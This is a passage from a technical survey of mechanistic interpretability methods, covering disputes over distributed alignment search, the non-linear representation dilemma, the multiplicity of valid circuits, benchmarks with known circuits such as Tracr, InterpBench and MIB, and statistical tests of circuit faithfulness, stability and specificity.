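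Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the labels in the copying network are artificial. Rotating its hidden layer can make the illusory direction take over the third unit's role. They reply that in a real transformer, the equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

The other dispute is over how much the GPT-2 result shows. Wu and colleagues argue that the search found nothing, because only 4.2% of answers switched in a model that gets 91.6% right. They point out that a measure based on logits can fall by half without any answers changing, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often share a signal. They argue that a component that consistently removes half of the logit difference is important, and that three like it would change the answer.

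The two groups' measurements agree quite well. In their own search, Wu and colleagues reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. No single attention head in layer 8 scored above about 0%, and the two that Wang and colleagues had singled out scored less than 20% together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the position signal is spread over many heads. This may overstate the spread, since a head that changes the logits a lot without changing the answer still scores zero.

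The evidence for the direction in the residual stream includes more than its score. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without training on the model's answers, which direction would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching along that direction switched 45.1% of answers. A learned direction is more convincing when a separate calculation like this connects it to components already known to read the signal.

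Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. A direction trained this way may simply return the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. This is ordinary overfitting, and it becomes much worse when the search isn't limited to rotations.

### When the alignment map can be anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a variable to occupy a straight direction. The researcher can apply any reversible function to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the reverse function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom the test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

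- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, as they do in practice. Roughly speaking, the activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated function can act as a lookup table. It recovers which inputs were used in the swap, looks up the algorithm's answer, and outputs activations that make the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

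The conditions are not very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

They then trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm checked the order of the names in indirect-object sentences and chose the answer accordingly. Untrained models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because those models could not do the task. The result is strong evidence that the map itself can supply the computation researchers hope to find in the model.

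Rotations, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in the largest model only after full training. On a simpler task with a small MLP, rotations matched the algorithm much better in the first two layers than in the third, which would suggest that the algorithm's variables are in the first two. The difference between layers disappeared with the flexible map. A claim about location can therefore depend on the kind of map a researcher allows.

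Restricting the search to rotations is reasonable if models store variables along straight directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly, though there were examples in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The lack of examples in large models is only modest evidence that they store variables along straight directions, since most searches have looked for such directions.

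Testing on new inputs offers some protection, but the result can depend on how those inputs differ from the training data. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. Training can also fail to find a map that exists. On the simpler task, accuracy for one of the algorithms stayed at about 50% even with the flexible map, although further experiments suggested that a larger map could have done better.

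### Many explanations for one small network

Swapping along straight directions doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The network that adds three numbers could keep a, b and c in separate neurons until the last step and then add all three at once, without ever computing a + b. A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0) would still change the sum of the first two neurons to its value on the source input, so the network would pass every test for S. With swaps along (0, 1, 1), it would also pass every test for the hypothesis that it adds b and c first.

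Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this problem is in networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether each input is the only 1.

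They first searched for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping every subnetwork that still gave the right answers, which left 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate whose value matched its activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

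Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped the densest circuits.

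These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. Two circuits that differ by one idle neuron count separately, although most people would say they describe the same mechanism. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a subnetwork can easily get everything right. A circuit has more chances to fail on a language task. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

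The problem persisted in another test with a larger network and realistic data. Méloux and colleagues trained the network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few layers using the signals that real images produced there. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. This network is far from a transformer trained on text, and nobody can exhaustively count the circuits in a large language model, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that only one valid circuit exists.

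Choosing the smallest circuit would not settle which explanation is correct, because in these experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and a circuit with one extra neuron might be more accurate. Finding the smallest circuit can also be infeasible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of circuit discovery are computationally intractable, including the search for the smallest circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour. Under standard assumptions, no method can guarantee an answer to these problems for every network in a time that remains manageable as networks grow.

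The proofs concern the hardest cases, so a search may still do well on a particular trained model. But the researcher usually can't confirm that no smaller circuit exists. Even Senthil Kumar's exhaustive tests covered only subsets of circuits he had already found, and a smaller circuit could have used different edges.

### Claims that don't need a unique explanation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state claims in the language of causal inference. A claim should specify the quantity the experiment estimates, the interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. Extending the result to other prompts requires further assumptions or evidence.

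In Makelov and colleagues' best result, patching one direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 8, between indirect-object prompts with the two names swapped, makes the model prefer the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. That claim remains true if other directions work as well. Calling this direction the model's position variable is a stronger claim, because it excludes alternatives that this patch does not test.

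Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations, the information is present, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations have a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. The third level, counterfactual evidence, is about a single case. It would show, for example, which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered.

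In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, researchers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They had to decide how much a verb such as "encodes" implies, and they acknowledge that such verbs may just be the field's usual wording. The figure is therefore better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

Joshi and colleagues are stricter about counterfactual claims than seems necessary for neural networks. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run the same prompt again with one head removed. If the answer changes, the head was necessary for the original answer on that prompt, given the chosen replacement value and everything else the experiment held fixed. Joshi and colleagues are right that researchers need to state what was held fixed. For example, whether removing the name movers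 matters depends on whether the experiment lets the backup heads' outputs change in response.

How much uniqueness a researcher needs also depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right group of directions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from related ones. In the network that adds three numbers, swapping along (1, 1, 0) reliably changes the answer by the difference in a + b. A researcher who only wants to control the answer can rely on that prediction as long as it holds on new inputs. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network adds a and b first, even though every swap came out as predicted.

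## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Researchers cannot check a circuit found in GPT-2 small against a known correct one, since even the circuits identified by hand may be wrong. They can instead build a model to carry out a mechanism they have chosen, run the search on it, and compare the result with what they built.

### Building the answer in

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. For example, a program might compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, one MLP block marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and a head in the next layer averages the marks. On the input "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and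 3/4. A circuit search on this model should return exactly that block, that head and the connections they use.

Compiled models differ from ordinary ones in ways that probably make the search easier. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), their heads use only hard attention, which either selects a position or ignores it. They also tend to have more layers than the program needs and a much wider residual stream than usual, so the program's variables don't have to share directions. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of their models by gradient descent to study what happens when variables do share directions.

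Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept the known circuits but trained new weights to follow them. They assigned each step of a circuit to a component of a fresh transformer, then trained the model on interchange interventions, which replace a component's activation with its activation on another input. If the component had an assigned step, the answer had to change as it would in the circuit; otherwise, it had to stay the same. Training continued until the interventions gave the required answer on every validation input. The collection has 85 models based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. That last model has 6 layers of 4 heads and a 64-dimensional residual stream, which makes it far smaller than GPT-2 small.

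These weights come from gradient descent, so they should look more like an ordinary model's than compiled weights do. But each model does a single narrow task, and the training makes self-repair unlikely, because a backup head that compensated for a swapped activation would move the output away from the predicted answer. A search method could therefore do well on these models and still fail to handle the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

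### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. The circuit track uses indirect-object sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and three others with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the right circuit for any of these pairs of task and model, so the benchmark can only compare methods with each other on them. The circuit is known for one extra model, which Mueller and colleagues trained in the same way as the InterpBench models to follow a chosen circuit for the indirect-object task.

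For the ordinary models, each method produces circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The benchmark plots faithfulness, where 1 again means a match with the full model, against circuit size and measures two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits scored 1.4 at half of all sizes and 0.6 at the other half, its CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but its CMD would be 0.4. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer can push faithfulness above 1, which improves the CPR and worsens the CMD.

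Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges, the ones a person could hope to read, cover only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they had half the edges, and then improved steadily, would have a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

For the model with a known circuit, the benchmark can check the edges themselves. It reports the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The table sets these scores beside the CMD on the same task in two ordinary models:

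| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
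| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG over inputs did best on average across the CPR and CMD results. On the known circuit, it only tied with information flow routes, which makes no patches and ranks an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input. Exact patching had the best CMD in GPT-2 small but the worst score on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that it ran on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it tests each edge alone. The shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the score, which was well below 0.5, because noise would normally pull it towards 0.5.

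The known-circuit column covers one small model and one task, which is too little to rank the methods. But only this column measures whether a method found the right edges, and its results give little support to the assumption that a lower CMD means a more accurate circuit.

The second track tests whether a method can find a variable inside an activation. In one task, the proposed algorithm adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so swapping the carry value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is usually interchange intervention accuracy.

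Distributed alignment search did best overall, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because it was the only method that learned its directions from the proposed algorithm. On the easier science questions in Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 76% across layers for the position of the right answer. Choosing among the activation's own dimensions gave 63%, choosing among sparse autoencoder features 54%, and swapping the whole activation 43%. Across the track, autoencoder features were generally no better than the original dimensions.

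The algorithms tested in this track are hypotheses about how the models solve each task, so a low score could mean either that the method missed the variable or that the model doesn't have it. For the carry variable, every method scored at about chance in Gemma, and alignment search averaged only 54% in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly. In a compiled model, they would have known whether the variable existed and how it was represented.

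Later entries improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores from four existing methods and raised the CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG over inputs and 2.30 for exact patching. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' logit differences were, on average, more than double the full model's. The method is therefore good at finding components that favour the right answer, but the resulting circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

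Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. Their method's CMD was at or near the best in most settings, but 0.45 on the multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain EAP reached 0.09. Arad and colleagues list no known-circuit scores for any of the new methods. On the second track, the gains came partly from non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' results are a reason to treat those gains with caution, because a flexible map can supply a computation that the model lacks.

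Researchers can also test an ordinary model on prompts chosen so that part of the expected mechanism is known in advance, as Rai and colleagues did with their mixture of addition and box problems. Of the edges in the circuit for the mixture, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither.

### Choosing between circuits of equal size

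Even a good search fails if the score used to choose among its results is highest for the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits in models trained on text. Three of the tasks (identifying indirect objects, comparing years and completing acronyms) use GPT-2 small, and the fourth, completing Python documentation, uses a four-layer model.

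Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score was the circuit's KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, with everything outside the circuit replaced by resampled activations, averages or zeros. The held-out score was how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always with resampled activations outside the circuit. For the year comparison, the held-out score was instead how often the circuit gave a valid year. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse held-out score. For example, suppose circuit A gives the model's answer 95% of the time and circuit B 92%, but B has the lower KL divergence. Choosing by faithfulness then selects B, which matches the model's answer 3 percentage points less often than A.

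In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues used no search at all. They took the published and known circuits and swapped some of their edges (whole heads for acronyms) for others from outside, replacing between one and three quarters of them. In the second, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned-mask method called Edge-SP 30 times on each task and compared the different circuits that each method returned. The table shows how often pairs were misranked on the four tasks with published circuits:

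| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss when misranked under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 2.75 points |
| Edited, comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% | 1.21 points |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% | 1.46 points |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 4.01 points |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
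| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

Ignoring ties, a score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of the pairs. Faithfulness under resampling does much better, but zero ablation on the edited year-comparison circuits does no better than chance. The mistakes there were also large, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Changing the output measure made little difference. For the circuits found by search, the overall misranking rate under resampling was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

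### What the held-out test can show

The rates for the search methods include many small losses, because Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference. Across the 959 misranked pairs under resampling, the median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs lost 5 points or more. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. The order within some pairs would probably reverse on different test prompts.

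The two measures also disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose the full model always gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. Circuit A gives the right name 0.55 on every prompt, while circuit B gives it 0.9 on 98% of prompts and 0.4 on the rest. A always chooses the same name as the model and B does so 98% of the time, so A has the better held-out behaviour. But the KL divergence from the model is about 0.29 for A and 0.01 for B. Ranking the circuits by KL divergence would therefore count as a misranking, even though B is arguably the better copy of the model.

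The held-out test also replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit, so it doesn't show the model in normal operation. If the researchers left those signals alone, they would be running the full model, and every circuit would score 100%. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on the year comparison therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank the same circuits very differently, but it shows that zero ablation's ranking is wrong only if resampling can be trusted.

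The models with known circuits give a stronger reason to distrust zero ablation. In the held-out test, the known circuits gave the full model's answer at least 97% of the time. Under zero ablation, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 539 of 1,769 comparisons between a known circuit and an edited one. In 364 of these, the two circuits were at least 5 points apart on the held-out test. The known circuit must have been the better one in all 364, because an edited circuit could not score 5 points above 97%. Under resampling, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in only 50 comparisons, and the gap was always less than 5 points. So when one of the two circuits was the right one, resampling rarely led to a serious mistake.

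Held-out behaviour is still a weak guide to whether a circuit is the right one. On nine of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the full model's answers more often, on average, than the known circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. In one model, circuits with three quarters of their edges swapped still gave the model's answer 90% of the time. The size limit also left room for many edges that don't matter, because Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component to make the known circuits run correctly in their setup. In one case, this turned 30 edges into 587. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being its mechanism, and claim only that faithfulness fails to track behaviour.

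### Restoring signals from outside the circuit

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive signals from outside it, and the test replaces those signals. A circuit might score well because it still works with the replacements, while a better circuit might score badly because it depends on a signal that the test replaced.

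To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results, half from InterpBench and half from the other four tasks. In every pair, the loss was at least 0.5 points, and faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They then picked some of the components that receive signals from outside the circuit and gave them the values from the full model's run on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 such restorations per pair, covering from about 80% of the receiving components down to 5%. A restoration succeeded if faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher on the first set of prompts and again on the second.

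They found a successful restoration for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the receiving components, typically a single component with 17 incoming connections. The circuits did not change, so this is direct evidence that the preference between two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them. It also shows that activations from real prompts can distort a component's output when they come from the wrong prompt.

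The figure of 96 does not estimate how many misrankings have this cause, because Geng and colleagues selected persistent cases with larger losses than usual, averaging 3.36 points, and required only one success in 50 attempts. If each attempt had a 6% chance of reversing the order and the attempts were independent, about 95% of pairs would have at least one success. The real attempts were not independent, because smaller restorations often came from within larger ones that had worked, but the calculation shows how easy the criterion is to meet. Large restorations also bring both circuits close to the full model, which leaves a smaller gap to reverse.

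Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and tried restorations only on pairs that faithfulness had misranked. If the same procedure reversed correct rankings just as easily, their results would show only that rankings are sensitive to outside signals, not that restoring those signals makes faithfulness more accurate.

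## Statistical tests of stability and specificity

The result of a circuit search is an estimate, because a different sample of prompts or different choices about method might have produced a different circuit. Case studies usually report one circuit and one score, without showing how much either would vary. They also often leave out a comparison with randomly chosen circuits, so a reader can't tell how impressive the score is.

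### Six choices behind one score

Faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits, and part of the reason is that it measures the test as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make before scoring a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace whole components, single edges or complete paths
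- what values to put in their place
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The listed options allow 384 combinations, though some would make little sense. Seven earlier studies, including those on gender bias, factual recall, indirect objects and comparing years, each used a different combination.

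Some of these choices are less interchangeable than they look. For example, restoring the circuit's components in a corrupted run is an easier test to pass than corrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run, because the restored components also send clean information along edges outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues rescored published circuits for indirect objects, Python documentation and facts about sports players, and found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the method often changed the scores significantly. For example, Wang and colleagues had described their indirect-object circuit in terms of connections between heads, but their figure of 87% came from replacing whole heads, which doesn't test whether the listed connections are enough. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, because a circuit doesn't have to compute anything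 that the replacement values already supply. They don't recommend one correct method.

### Testing circuits against an ideal and against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to score higher on a random prompt.
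- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To find out how much an unnecessary edge matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing edges from them. A real edge should have a larger effect than most of these.

The tests covered two circuits built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of the six, the induction circuit, copies the continuation of a repeated sequence.

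| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are demanding, and failing one can be less serious than it sounds. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit can fail the independence test even when the rest of the model can no longer do the task, if the remainder's poor scores still rise and fall with the full model's.

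Passes also need careful interpretation, because each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a small sample therefore makes a pass more likely. Passing is strong evidence, as Shi and colleagues regard it, only if the test had enough data to detect a real fault. The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. In two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

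They also propose an easier test, which compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. The published circuits were far from random by this standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 75 circuits they found for a copying task, and each did better than all 100 random sets with the same number of edges. If 10% of random sets were better than a given circuit, the chance of drawing none of them in 100 attempts would be about 1 in 38,000. If 1% were better, the chance would be 37%, so 100 comparisons can't show that a circuit is in the top 1%.

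The strength of a comparison with random circuits also depends on how the researcher draws them. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew edges from the whole graph without requiring them to connect, and many such sets probably can't carry the relevant information from the input to the output. Beating them shows that the search found something useful, but a method that chooses edges by their effect should do this easily. Circuits with only some edges swapped, like the ones Geng and colleagues used, are harder to beat.

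### How much the circuit changes between searches

Méloux also led *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which measured how much the circuits from repeated EAP-IG searches differ. It used the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 78 in common, have an index of 78 / 122, or 0.64.

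That was the average for comparing years in Llama 3.2 1B. On indirect objects, the same model averaged 0.88 and GPT-2 small averaged 0.89. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions averaged 0.85 for years and 0.74 for indirect objects, which reverses the order of the tasks. One circuit's stability is therefore a poor guide to another's, even in closely related models.

The circuits' error rates varied less than their edges. In the Llama models, the error typically varied by 4–10% of its average, so circuits with similar scores could still differ considerably in structure. In GPT-2 small, the error varied by 40% of its average, but that average was only about 0.01, so even small changes are large relative to it.

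Some of the variation comes from estimating effects with gradients. Edge scores from EAP varied more, relative to their average, than scores from exact ablation. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as showing that paraphrasing the prompts also changes EAP-IG circuits markedly.

### What a stability certificate guarantees

Anani and colleagues deal with this instability by running the search many times on random subsets of the prompts. Each prompt has a fixed chance of being left out of each subset. The method keeps an edge if it appears in more than a set share of the resulting circuits, such as 95%, and rules it out if it is absent from more than that share. The remaining edges are classed as undecided and are also left out of the final circuit.

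The guarantee follows from a simple calculation. Suppose that each subset leaves out any given prompt 60% of the time, and that someone then changes one prompt. In 60% of the subsets, that prompt is missing anyway, so the change makes no difference. It can therefore lower an edge's frequency by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, and most searches will still find the edge. Changing two prompts could lower the frequency by 64 points (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), so these settings protect against only one change. In general, with a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of changes covered is

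r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a majority of the searches will still agree after the change. Anani and colleagues state a stronger result, that an edge above the threshold stays above it, but the calculation doesn't support this. Suppose that a search finds an edge whenever at least one of six particular prompts is in the subset. The edge appears in 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, of the searches, just above the threshold. Deleting one of the six prompts lowers the frequency to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%, and the edge drops out of the final circuit.

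Protecting against more changes requires smaller subsets. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but each subset must then leave out nearly 99% of the prompts, which works only with a large set of prompts. With 1,000 subsets, the method takes only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search, because the searches can reuse one another's calculations.

Most of their experiments used image classifiers, and the only language model was GPT-2 small. On three language tasks, they compared how many of the model's edges the certified and ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed to reach their best accuracy, which was 100% for both. The certified circuits needed 12.9% of the edges for identifying indirect objects, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuits, and 1% for comparing years, compared with 4%. They chose the certification settings separately for each task and reported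 the best, so the reductions in size may be larger than a new user would get.

These results suggest that many unstable edges are unnecessary. But stability does not guarantee correctness, because a search that made the same mistake on every subset would still qualify for a certificate.

### Reuse and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same parts of a model matter from one prompt to the next, and whether they matter more for one task than for others. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

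For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and another 200 to measure accuracy. They scored either whole components or individual MLP neurons, and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit consisted of every unit that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 single-prompt circuits. They did the whole analysis once with EAP-IG and once with RelP.

Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87.5%. The specificity gap compares the damage from removing different circuits:

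specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A when A's circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on A when each other task's circuit is removed

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average. The gap is then 40 points. A gap of zero would mean that removing another task's circuit lowers the addition score as much, on average, as removing the addition circuit.

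| Units and search method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap, zero ablation | Average specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. This held for both search methods and both kinds of ablation. But the reuse figures depend on how a task's circuit is defined. When a component had to appear for every prompt instead of half of them, mean reuse under EAP-IG was only 38.5%.

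Component circuits have low specificity partly because they are large. A model has far fewer MLP blocks than attention heads, and EAP-IG ranked the blocks highly on every task. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the average circuit contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Removing that much of a model would probably ruin its performance on almost any task, so the circuit's own task could hardly suffer more than the others. When Li and Subramani limited circuits to the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. At 5%, removing a component circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as its own.

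The same problem affects their random baseline. They compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, with the same size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. This control is sensible because removing any large part of a model does some harm. But if a circuit contains all the MLP blocks, none are left for the random set. For component circuits found by EAP-IG, the comparison may therefore show mainly that MLP blocks matter more than heads. The specificity gap avoids this because it compares one task's circuit with another's.

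Changing the search method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. For circuits of equal size, these values correspond to sharing about 37% and 72% of components. The methods may disagree partly because they estimate different things. RelP took its gradients on the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a component, while EAP-IG averaged gradients between the two prompts.

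Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that were in all six EAP-IG circuits for Llama 3.2 3B to see what the tasks had in common. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head put 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that have nothing to copy. Another attended mostly to the body of the prompt, especially the digits in addition problems and the names in indirect-object sentences. These look like general-purpose components, but the researchers did not analyse the MLP blocks.

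They also removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. This usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception. When its exclusive components were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and only 25% on other tasks. So component circuits can contain something specific to their task, at least for arithmetic.

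Neuron circuits had an exception in the other direction, as removing the neurons shared across indirect-object prompts left accuracy on that task unchanged. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts also did no harm, but removing the top 10% of features for each prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. On the other tasks, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits. Average reuse was higher for features (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%), but still far below that of whole components.

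### When different circuits do the same job

Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that the circuits for indirect objects and for questions about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of their heads. Researchers have often taken shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. An overlap of this size is weak evidence for that if unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, also share most of their components, because the shared heads might be ones that nearly every task needs.

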